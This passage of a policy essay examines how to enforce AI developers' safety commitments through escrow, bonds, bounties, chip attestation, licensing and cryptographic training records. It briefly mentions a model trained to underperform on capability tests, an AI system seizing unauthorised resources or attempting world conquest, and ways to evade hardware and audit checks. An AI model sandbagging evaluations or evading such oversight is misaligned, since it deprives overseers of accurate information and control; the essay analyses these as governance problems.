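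That law protects people who license a product and want to keep using it. A provider or regulator that wants a model kept out of use is not a licensee, so it may not be protected. The trustee who takes over a bankrupt company has to turn its property into money, and a developer's weights may be the most valuable thing it owns.

A government can also override an escrow agreement. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* notes that the White House already has the final say on model releases. A directive like the one Anthropic received in June could stop a custodian from giving weights to a foreign beneficiary, or even from letting its own foreign staff handle them.

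### The example promise in escrow

For the test clause, a custodian could hold the key until the named evaluator confirmed that testing was finished. But the evaluator and the engineers completing the model need to run it before then. Under model locking, they could all run it on authorised chips, where early use would be as hard to tell from testing as it is on rented chips. A deposited report would prove that a test took place by a certain date, but not that staff had waited for the test before using the model.

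Depositing a copy of the weights would make the weights clause slightly riskier, since thieves could also steal them from the custodian. Withholding the key would help only if the developer had no usable copy of its own. The clause also has no end date, so the custodian would have to outlast the model's usefulness and perhaps the developer itself.

A custodian could enforce the waiting clause by holding the model's key for 60 days, which requires no judgement, but this would also block uses that the clause allows. The clause forbids only using the model to write code for its successor. The developer may sell access to customers from the first day if the evaluator has finished, but the key that lets the model answer customers would also let it write that code. If the custodian kept the model locked for all 60 days, the developer would lose two months of sales that it never promised to forgo.

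## How would a bond work, and how large would it have to be?

A developer that posts a bond puts up a sum of money before the training run, gets it back if it keeps its promise and loses it otherwise. Because only its money is at risk, the developer could keep the key and sell the model from the first day. The sum is a cash version of Raub's hostage. People often confuse such bonds with liability insurance and catastrophe bonds, which pay out after harm.

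| | Who provides the money | What leads to a payment | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit or surety bond | The developer, or a surety company on its behalf | The developer breaks a promise | The developer, or the surety if it can't recover the money |
| Liability insurance | An insurer, in return for premiums | Someone suffers harm for which the developer is liable | Mostly the insurer |
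| Catastrophe bond | Investors, in return for interest | A defined disaster occurs | The investors |

If a developer skips a promised safety test and nothing goes wrong, it forfeits its deposit, but its insurer and the buyers of its catastrophe bond pay nothing. Of these three arrangements, only the deposit or surety bond directly binds the developer's conduct before harm happens.

The other two can influence conduct through their conditions and prices. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes small AI vendors that must adopt insurers' safeguards to get the insurance they need to win business customers. But insurers have no good models of the risks from frontier AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the one for nuclear accidents.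 Trout (2024) notes that governments have often provided such cover when private insurers would not. A backstop would help victims but would not hold a developer to a promise.

A surety company guarantees the payment, so its client does not have to lock up the whole sum. The surety charges a fee, may demand collateral and normally has the right to recover from the client whatever it pays out. It therefore has good reason to check whether the client is likely to keep its word.

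### Oil wells and the cost of cleaning them up

The United States has required such bonds from oil and gas companies on federal land for decades. The Bureau of Land Management leases the land, and the company must plug its wells and restore the site when production ends. If the company goes bankrupt or abandons the site, the bureau uses the bond to pay for the work.

Bonds should work well for oil and gas wells, because the bureau can find an abandoned well and the company gains roughly what it would have spent on clean-up. A bond equal to that cost would remove most of the incentive to abandon the well. The bureau estimates that clean-up costs an average of $71,000 per well, but in 2023 it held bonds averaging only $3,873 per well, or about 5% of that cost, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026).

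The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, judged in *Oil and Gas* (2019) that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells were probably too small to restore all the wells they covered. Those bonds covered 99.5% of the wells in the data, according to the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats (*Chair Grijalva, Rep. Lowenthal Release GAO Report on Taxpayer Exposure*). The minimum bond amounts dated from 1951 and 1960, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. They also did not depend on the number of wells, so a company with 100 wells in a state could post the same $25,000 as a company with ten.

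| What the bond covers | Minimum before 2024 | Minimum set in 2024 | Proposed in June 2026 | Median clean-up cost | Average clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lease | $10,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 | $71,000 | $994,000 |
| All of a company's leases in a state | $25,000 | $500,000 | $25,000 | $497,000 | $4.7 million |

Between July 2017 and April 2019 the bureau identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up itself. Congress later provided $4.7 billion for abandoned wells across the country, though only $250 million of it was for federal land. In 2024 the bureau raised the minimum bonds to levels that would cover the median company's cleanup costs but not the average, which is higher because a few companies have many wells.

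The Bureau of Land Management now wants to reverse the increase. In *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), it argues that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken companies' incentive to clean up, but expects to catch problems by reviewing every bond at least once every five years and demanding more where necessary. That isn't very reassuring, because the bureau could already demand more before 2024, yet 82% of bonds stood at the minimum. Taxpayers for Common Sense estimates that the change would expose the public to $6.2 billion in costs, although the public would pay that much only if every operator failed to clean up. The comment period closed in August, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule.

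Inflation made the oil bonds inadequate over decades, but an AI developer's bond could become inadequate within a single training run if the model turns out to be more valuable than expected.

### The size of the bond

Take an invented developer that would gain $2 billion by releasing a model before the promised tests. For the bond alone to deter it, the expected loss has to be greater than that gain:

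| Chance that the developer is caught and forfeits the bond | The bond must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 billion |
| 50% | $4 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion |

These numbers are illustrative. The percentage is the chance that somebody discovers the breach multiplied by the chance that the developer then loses the money. If outsiders would discover 60% of breaches, and five in six of those led to forfeiture, the combined chance would be 50%. If only half of the discovered breaches led to forfeiture, the combined chance would fall to 30%, and the bond would have to exceed $6.7 billion. Lost customers or a large statutory fine would add to the developer's losses, so the bond could be smaller.

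An honest developer gets its money back, but it still pays for having the money tied up. Suppose the deposit earns six percentage points a year less than the developer could earn by investing the money in its business. Holding a $4 billion bond through the hypothetical 87-day run and the 60-day wait would then cost about $97 million, and a $20 billion bond would cost about $483 million. A developer that intends to keep its promise therefore has a financial reason to let outsiders check on it, because better detection allows a smaller bond.

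### AI risk bonds

The best-known proposals for AI are modelled on catastrophe bonds. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026), published in the Cambridge journal *Data & Policy*, covers unpredictable behaviour by AI systems already in use. A developer would define a payout event, such as a system persistently giving wrong answers where accuracy matters, and sell bonds that cover it. The investors' principal would stay in escrow. If the event occurred, some or all of it would compensate the victims. Otherwise, the investors would get their principal back with interest.

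Independent auditors would assess how well the developer manages its risks and whether its definition of the event is credible. Investors would use the auditors' ratings to decide what interest to demand. To keep auditors independent, a neutral body could assign them in rotation from an approved pool, and rules could bar them from selling other services to the developers they audit.

The article includes a model of the interest rate. Investors believe that an AI system's effect on the world, Z, follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution with mean μ and spread s. The payout event occurs if Z is as bad as some negative threshold τ, or worse. Its probability is

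q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

An investor can put one unit of capital into a safe asset, which returns r, or into the bond, which returns R if there is no payout and nothing if there is. Investors dislike risk, to a degree measured by a. They move their money until the two choices are equally attractive, which happens when

1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)).

With a = 1 and a safe return of 4% (r = 1.04), the bond must pay 7.8% interest if the chance of a payout is 2%, and about 27% if the chance is 10%. If the chance is above roughly 35%, no interest rate would attract a buyer. A developer can therefore borrow more cheaply if investors think its system will do more good on average. It also pays less interest if they are more certain what the system will do, provided they expect it to do better than the threshold.

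Papyshev and colleagues model how investors choose between two assets, but not how a developer decides how careful to be. Their model therefore can't show that a higher interest rate would change the developer's decision, and it doesn't establish their conclusion that markets can govern AI risks.

Letting developers write their own triggers could also reward narrow ones. Papyshev and colleagues expect investors to demand more interest when a trigger is too narrow or too lenient. In their own model, however, investors accept less interest when a trigger is harder to meet, because a payout is less likely. If a developer tightened the definition until the chance of a payout fell from 2% to 0.2%, the interest rate in the example above would drop from 7.8% to 4.4%. An auditor could give the narrow trigger a poor rating, but an investor who cares only about getting the money back would still prefer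 it. The victims would want a broader trigger, but they have no part in the sale.

### Catastrophe bonds for the largest developers

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers (January 2026), is about much larger disasters, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them a yearly sum called a coupon. Part of the coupon would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of the developer's safety practices, so a careless developer would pay more.

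The commentary discusses three kinds of trigger for payment. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources, leads to faster payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. An industry-wide total of AI-related losses avoids arguments over whose model was responsible, but makes each developer less accountable for its own failures. A bond could also combine the first two, so that a measurable event freezes the money until a court confirms liability.

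The price estimate starts from an expected loss of 2% of the investors' money each year. Investors would want several times that amount on top because nobody knows the true risk, which brings the coupon to between 10% and 14%. Five developers each paying about $10 million a year could support between $350 million and $500 million of cover in total. The commentary suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

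At the starting size, the incentive would be weak. A developer with $100 million of cover would pay only $4 million more a year if a poor safety rating raised its coupon from 10% to 14%. If a disaster happened, the investors would lose the principal, so the developer would be partly protected from the consequences of its own carelessness. The commentary also suggests that regulators could require a minimum amount of cover for a licence. This would provide money for victims, but it would not make the developer wait for an evaluator.

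### Paying people to report a breach

Fine-insured bounties would work mainly by raising the chance of detection. The economist Robin Hanson proposed them in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* as a way to enforce criminal law privately. Courts would punish almost every crime with a fine, everyone would carry insurance that could pay it, and private bounty hunters would find and prosecute offenders for a reward. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson suggests a fine equal to the harm done by the crime divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If a crime did $1 billion of harm and the offender had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would be $2 billion plus enforcement costs.

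Unlike the bond calculation, which starts from the developer's gain, Hanson's formula starts from the harm. Someone who gains more than the harm they cause can therefore still come out ahead by committing the offence and paying the fine. That may be acceptable for ordinary harms that money can make good, but a provider that wants a test carried out needs a bond based on the gain.

*Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on LessWrong, applies the idea to a ban on advancing AI. In its example, Arkansas fines anyone who tries to advance AI $1,000 and gives the money to whoever reports them. Every additional colleague is another person who might report the work and collect the reward. Insurers would also charge more to people who looked suspicious, such as those who had bought many chips.

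Extra witnesses can greatly reduce the bond needed. If every report leads to forfeiture, and one employee knows about a breach and has a 20% chance of reporting it, deterring a $2 billion gain takes a bond of more than $10 billion. If ten employees know and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, somebody reports in about 89% of cases, and a bond of about $2.2 billion is enough. Real colleagues influence one another, so the reduction would probably be smaller.

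The website Extinction Bounties promotes the idea, but its page *The Catches* lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects among the problems. If someone who is guilty cannot pay the bounty, the site's fallback is ordinary jail. The LessWrong post calls the plan a "hare-brained scheme".

AI risk bonds, catastrophe bonds for frontier developers and fine-insured bounties against AI work are all still proposals. No frontier developer appears to have publicly posted a bond that it would lose if it broke a pre-training commitment.

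### When forfeiture becomes a price

Some gains from breaking a promise are too large for a bond to offset. A $500 million bond, the top of the estimate for the first catastrophe bonds, would not deter the hypothetical developer even if forfeiture were certain, because breaking its promise by releasing early would still leave it $1.5 billion better off. At a 50% chance of forfeiture, the same bond would deter a developer only if it stood to gain less than $250 million.

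A bond that the developer loses all at once also stops deterring breaches after the first one. If staff use a model on the second day of a 60-day wait and the developer forfeits the whole bond, it has no more of the bond to lose by using the model for the other 58 days. An article in Noema describes a similar problem with liability for disasters. Once the damages would bankrupt a company and exhaust its insurance, the company has no further financial reason to avoid more harm.

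The developer can also dispute the breach, and whoever decides the matter needs clear terms to apply. A provider that would keep the forfeited money has a motive to contrive a breach, as Williamson warned. American courts might also refuse to enforce a $4 billion bond in a chip rental contract because they consider it a penalty. A bond required by statute would probably be safer from that objection.

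Large bonds are hardest on small companies. The Bureau of Land Management reports that many small oil operators lack the credit to get a surety bond at a reasonable price, and are asked for heavy collateral. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government, notes their complaint that the surety market did not solve the problem. An AI start-up would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale. The post *Foom Liability* suggests a penalty of around $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, when an AI system seriously attempts world conquest but is stopped before it clearly harms anyone innocent. It warns that a much larger penalty would leave only the wealthiest organisations able to work on artificial general intelligence.

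A forfeited bond can pay for plugging an oil well, but it can't recall published weights or bring back people killed in an attack. The main purpose of a bond against harms like these is to prevent them, and a bond forfeited after they happen has failed at that, however large it was.

### A bond for each clause

For the test clause, the size of the bond depends on who uses the model early. If the developer opens it to customers before the evaluator has finished, outsiders will almost certainly notice, so a bond of a little over $2.2 billion might deter a developer that stands to gain $2 billion. Early use by the developer's own staff is much harder to detect. If that use were also worth $2 billion and the chance of forfeiture were only 10%, the bond would have to exceed $20 billion.

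The weights clause is cheaper to secure. A developer that sells hosted access usually has less to gain by giving the model away, and publication is easy to detect. If publishing the weights were worth $200 million to the developer and forfeiture were 90% likely, a bond of about $222 million would be enough, and tying it up would cost the developer about $13 million a year. But the clause has no end date, so the developer would have to pay this indefinitely or agree on a date when the bond expires. The terms would also have to cover theft, because a developer whose weights appeared online could claim they had been stolen.

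The waiting clause lasts only 60 days, but evidence of a breach may take much longer to emerge. If the developer got its bond back on the 61st day, it would lose nothing if a former employee revealed a breach six months later. Keeping a $20 billion bond in place for an extra year would cost the developer $1.2 billion at the same six-point difference in returns, more than half of the $2 billion it would gain from a breach.

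## What can AI chips attest about their own use?

The waiting clause needs such a large bond because outsiders would probably miss a breach. A more trustworthy record of what the chips did could help them detect one. Compute providers already keep records, but a regulator has to trust the provider to report them honestly. With attestation, the chip signs a statement about its identity, software or activity, and an outsider can check the signature without trusting the chip's owner.

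### How a chip signs a report

Attestation relies on a pair of matching numbers called keys. The private key signs, and the public key lets anyone check the signature.

1. The maker builds a private key into the chip and issues a certificate linking the matching public key to a genuine chip.
2. The chip measures its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it, by computing a short fingerprint. Almost any change to the firmware produces a different fingerprint.
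3. An outsider sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. The outsider uses the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed the report, then compares the fingerprint with those of approved firmware.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, includes a check like this in Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of chips. A program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to Nvidia's verification service, which compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs once a day or whenever the customer asks.

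Passing an attestation check means that the chip is genuine and had approved firmware at the time. The check doesn't show what the customer was running, so a chip training a frontier model and one forecasting the weather can both pass.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the older Hopper generation. Hopper's H100 chip also has built-in keys and can produce signed reports, so this is a limit of the service. Intel lists support in its separate attestation service for both the H100 and Blackwell's B200, singly or in groups.

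The H100 also has counters for its arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. These are meant for finding faults, and they offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify their readings.

### Three kinds of claim about a workload

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of verification that chips might support. Compute accounting measures how much work the chips did. Workload classification identifies the kind of work, such as pre-training. Detailed workload verification confirms specific facts about the work, such as that the developer ran a certain safety test.

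Hardware mechanisms for governing AI compute are at very different stages of development, which proposals often fail to mention. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), Samar Ansari of the University of Chester complains that almost everyone who writes about such mechanisms is a policy researcher, lawyer or political scientist, and that they invoke "on-chip metering" or "hardware kill switches" without asking whether anyone can build them, how soon and at what cost, or what sort of attacker they could withstand. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms from deployable to speculative, using published work rather than hardware tests, and chose the more cautious source where sources disagreed.

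| | What it needs | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Meters that the owner can't falsify, a protected signing key, and a full list of the chips in the run | Needs research and development |
| Workload classification | Readings from chips or network equipment, and software that can interpret them | Deployable if customers cooperate; needs more engineering if they disguise their work |
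| Detailed workload verification | Protected computing across all the chips involved, and an agreed way to check the data or test | Needs research and development |

Compute accounting would use signed reports from chips to add up the operations in a training run. In the hypothetical run, 20,000 chips worked for 87 days. If each had a reliable meter, it would sign a report of about 3 × 10^21 operations, and an auditor's total would be 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the developer submitted reports from only 15,000 chips, the total would be 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and checking the signatures would not reveal the omission because they would all be valid.

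The auditor therefore also needs to know which chips worked together. O'Gara and colleagues describe designs in which chips check one another's identities before exchanging data, which would leave evidence of which chips took part. Identifying all the chips is harder when a developer spreads a run over several data centres, because the auditor has to know about every data centre involved.

Ansari compares three ways to build the meter. The cheapest is to adapt the existing counters, which might be enough for a domestic regulator dealing with cooperative providers. The second is to spread thousands of tiny security circuits across the chip. One published design uses up to 10,000 circuits of about 40,000 transistors each, which together equal 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits so small leave enough room for defences against tampering. The third is to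 seal a separate processor and the AI chip inside one enclosure, which is easier to defend but creates a single point of failure. Ansari would reserve this design for international agreements, where the incentive to cheat is stronger.

A customer may be able to make one kind of work look like another, whether the workload is classified on the chip or from a provider's records. A signature proves that the readings came from a real chip, but software still has to interpret them.

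Detailed verification would be the most useful for a promise about testing. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what happens inside. A developer could run an agreed test there and give a regulator a signed result without handing over the model's weights.

Ansari, citing a 2025 paper, wrote in April that Nvidia's version did not yet extend this protection across several chips. Intel's list of supported chips suggests that attestation, at least, now works across several. But attesting how a group of chips is configured falls far short of proving what 20,000 of them did over a whole training run. When a developer divides the work among so many chips, only some of them handle the training data directly, and O'Gara and colleagues list checking that data as an open problem.

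A signed test result can also be authentic but still misleading. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, James Petrie and colleagues describe verifiable tests of a model's abilities, but warn that a developer might train the model to do badly on them. They call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

### Chips that need a licence to keep working

Attestation gives an outsider evidence and leaves the response to people. Some researchers would have the chip enforce a rule directly. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, combines attestation with operating licences. A security module on each chip would look for a licence key that the maker or a regulator renews periodically, and block the chip if the key had expired. (This licence is a piece of code. It is separate from the legal permission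 in a staged licence, although a regulator could make one depend on the other.)

The same year, RAND, a research organisation, described a version called offline licensing. The licence covers a fixed amount of computing, which a meter on the chip counts down. According to Ansari, a chip with an expired licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. If that happened halfway through the hypothetical run, the remaining 43.5 days of work would take almost 12 years.

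To prevent forgery, the issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip stores the public key in memory that its owner can't change. Each licence also names its chip and carries a serial number, so the owner can't share or reuse it. O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, a commercial product through which customers buy licences to unlock features of a chip they already own. It shows that makers can build and sell licensed chips, but it doesn't have to withstand attacks by a customer with billions of dollars at stake.

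CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could build adequately secure versions in 18 months to four years. Ansari quotes an estimate that it might take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work had begun in earnest in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the chips would be widespread only between late 2031 and spring 2034. CNAS suggested starting sooner with simple licences that makers could add through firmware updates, then with chips that show visible signs of tampering, which inspectors would have to check in person.

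### Flexible guarantees and the owner's own promise

A licence allows or forbids computing in general, whereas Petrie and colleagues want chips that can follow more specific rules. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, uses the sealed-enclosure design. A second chip, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure, and can inspect and encrypt whatever passes through. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

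The guarantee processor could report on the chip's work or enforce rules. For example, it could require regular tests during a large training run and stop the run if the model scored above a limit. Chips could combine their records to prove that a run stayed below a set number of operations without revealing the exact figure. They could also encrypt a model's weights, as in the model locking proposed for escrow.

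Either the owner alone or a group of governments could set the rules. The chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working, so that the rules could change as AI does. This would help a regulator but would be risky for anyone relying on an old rule, unless the design also limits who may weaken that rule.

The time-limited commitments described at the start, which even the chip's owner couldn't revoke early, depend on this hardware. They need a reliable clock to end on schedule, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists one among the parts of the guarantee processor.

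A developer that has bound all its chips in this way can still use somebody else's. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and Petrie accept that a determined violator could train a forbidden model on a stockpile of chips without the mechanism. They propose supervising factories, registering chips and data centres, and having intelligence agencies look for secret ones. The problem is smaller if the promise covers only certain chips. A provider could rely on the rules within its own data centre, but a regulator concerned with everything a developer does could not.

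Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, though early versions might be less secure and support simpler rules. Ansari classes the idea as "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype.

### What makers and lawmakers had agreed to by December 2026

Governments and chip makers have made the most progress on verifying where chips are, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. A server at a known place sends a chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the location. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according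 to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

Nvidia first offered location checks as an option. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the software combines attestation with network delays to estimate which country a chip is in. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that the software has no kill switch or other way to disable a chip remotely.

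On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence mandatory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. The company wanted "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Bloomberg saw this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

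The service already covers more than 100,000 chips, enough for five training runs as large as the hypothetical one. Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement, and it doesn't apply to American cloud companies, which a developer like the one in the example would probably use for training.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry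 Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is believable because Nvidia was about to impose its own location checks.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

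Nvidia's requirement and the reported terms of the bill give chip makers and governments practice in running attestation on a large scale, but neither would make a chip record what its owner trains or stop working when a licence expires. A provider that wanted proof of a safety test would still need chips and software that nobody sells.

### Trusting the maker and the licensor

An attestation is reliable only while the private key that signs it stays secret, because anyone who obtains the key can sign false reports. Researchers have defeated the protections of some trusted execution environments in commercial use. CNAS warns that makers don't usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and a developer that owns its chips is in that position.

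Ansari thinks protection can be imperfect. Companies should find it more expensive to get round the protection than to comply. For states, which can afford specialised laboratories, it should be enough that tampering leaves evidence for inspectors to find. Ansari expects companies to try mostly cheap attacks on software, to avoid reporting duties or licence costs. But the developer in the last section would gain $2 billion from breaking its promise, so it could afford far more expensive attacks.

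With Fleet Intelligence, outsiders also have to trust Nvidia, which issues the keys, decides what counts as approved firmware and runs the service that checks it. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Aarne and Petrie suggest open designs that anyone can inspect, or two processors, from rival groups of countries, that must agree before the chip can operate. The mathematics behind the signatures could also turn out to be weak, and if it is fixed in the hardware, owners may have to replace their chips.

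Licensing gives even more power to whoever controls it. An official who can withhold a key can slow a competitor, a university or a foreign hospital as easily as a developer that broke its promise. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic few reasons when it suspended access to two models in June 2026, and a licensing system could let officials act just as abruptly against any owner of advanced chips. Petrie and colleagues discuss requiring several governments to approve certain actions, which would make abuse harder but could give each government a veto.

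The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about whether its chips contained backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. The suspicion has some historical basis. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let government agencies listen if they established their authority to do so. Objections over privacy and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) treats it as an example of what designers should avoid.

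Chip reports can also reveal trade secrets, and a developer that fears leaks to its rivals may race harder to stay ahead. One protection is to report only whether a run crossed a limit. Another is for a government to monitor only high-end data-centre AI chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and exempt phones and home computers.

A sensitive alarm would cause trouble even for honest owners. Suppose each sealed enclosure held one chip and gave a false alarm once every ten years. The 20,000 chips of the hypothetical run would then produce about 480 false alarms in 87 days, or more than five a day. If every alarm erased a key or disabled a chip, the developer would have good reason to want them switched off.

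### The example promise on attested chips

A chip could one day provide evidence for the test clause by signing a report that the named evaluator's test ran on a model with a certain fingerprint at a certain time. This would be stronger evidence than a dated document in escrow. To show that its staff had also waited for the test before using the model, the developer would need records from every chip that could have run it, including any it rented.

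Chips could help enforce part of the waiting clause. Under a rule like those Petrie and colleagues describe, the chips could block any training run above a set size for 60 days, and the developer could not use those chips to go back on its commitment. But chips could not distinguish requests for help with the successor from ordinary customer requests any better than a provider could, so someone would still have to examine what the staff had asked for.

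Attestation helps least with the weights clause. Even a complete and accurate record of every chip and operation in the training run only describes how the developer made the model. It doesn't limit what the developer does with the weights afterwards, and the record would still be accurate if the developer published them the next day.

Model locking could prevent this. But Aarne and Petrie point out that while breaking a limit on training would take many compromised chips, getting a powerful model out might take just one. They suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in 1,000. If n chips in a large batch were compromised, the chance of testing at least one of them would be

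1 − (1 − 1/1000)^n.

That is 63% for 1,000 compromised chips and 0.1% for a single one.

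## What can cryptography prove about a training run or a test?

A chip's signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip and the company that made it. Some cryptographic evidence depends on neither, and the simplest kind takes almost no resources to produce.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, often 64 letters and digits. Anyone who has the file can quickly recompute its fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same fingerprint. Someone who publishes the fingerprint now and the file next year can show that the file hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this a hash commitment, but it commits the publisher only to the contents of the file.

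Suppose that an evaluator writes a test plan before the training run, with 500 questions and a pass mark of 90%. If it published the plan, the developer could train the model on the questions. It publishes the fingerprint instead and reveals the plan after the test. If somebody lowered the pass mark to 80% once the results were in, the fingerprint would no longer match. (The evaluator should first add a long random number to the file. Otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short plan and check each guess against the fingerprint.)

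The fingerprint can't show that the questions were any good, that anyone put them to the model, or that this was the evaluator's only plan. If the evaluator never reveals the plan, outsiders can't learn anything about it from the fingerprint's 64 characters.

### Keeping a record of the run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied fingerprints to the training run itself, so that governments could enforce rules on large models and check one another's compliance. (Chinchilla is a language model.) The developer would keep a training transcript, which contains:

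- the settings needed to repeat the run, including the random seed from which software generates the starting weights;
- the training data, in the order in which the model read them;
- checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals.

Shavit suggests recording fingerprints of the settings and data before training, when nobody knows exactly which weights it will produce. This would make it much harder to invent a false training history that fits the finished model. During the run, the chips would occasionally save fingerprints of the weights in their memory, and an inspector could compare these with the transcript.

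Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier instead picks a checkpoint, trains from it on the recorded data, and checks whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint. It won't match exactly, because chips introduce tiny random differences. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would do this on a cluster they both trust, with no connection to outside networks.

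Suppose the developer divides the hypothetical 87-day run into 1,000 segments and misreports 50 of them. A verifier who re-runs 50 segments at random has about a 93% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. This takes 5% of the original run's computing, or about $4.2 million at the invented price of $2 per chip-hour. If only one segment is false, the chance falls to 5%. *SciCheck* (2026) chooses the segments with a random number that doesn't exist until after the fingerprints are on record, so the developer can't know which ones the verifier will check.

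Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a cheaper test that a verifier can apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that a language model briefly remembers text it has just read. For a piece of training text d and a checkpoint W, they measure this as

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d.

If the transcript is true, memorisation of d should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and in published checkpoints of the Pythia models. The pattern was clearer in larger models. Sampling 1% of the data was enough, and at that rate their new tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

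Choi and colleagues then made false transcripts. The memorisation test could detect when a transcript listed data that the model had not read, even if only 5% of a segment was false. Re-running segments exposed undeclared extra data. They also derive the random seed from the fingerprints of all the training data, so changing a single item would reshuffle the entire order and the checkpoints would no longer match it.

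These tests are statistical, and Choi and colleagues accept that some false transcripts would pass, especially if only a little of the data is wrong. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own training material, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. This gap is larger now than in 2023, because models such as OpenAI's o3 owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

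Some newer schemes make the record more complete. *OVIG* (2026) fixes the starting model, the data and the training rules, including when to stop, before training begins. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides training into blocks, saves the model's state only at the block boundaries, and recomputes the steps within a block when an auditor asks. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that this method adds 11% to 36% overhead to training and, for a model with 14 billion parameters, stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training samples.

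### Proving without revealing

Re-running a segment of a training run requires the data and the weights, so the developer has to trust either the verifier or a shared cluster with them. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by letting the developer convince an outsider that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private numbers that went into it.

The developer first rewrites the computation as a very long list of equations and commits to every number in them. The verifier then asks random questions, which a developer who had committed to false numbers could almost never answer correctly.

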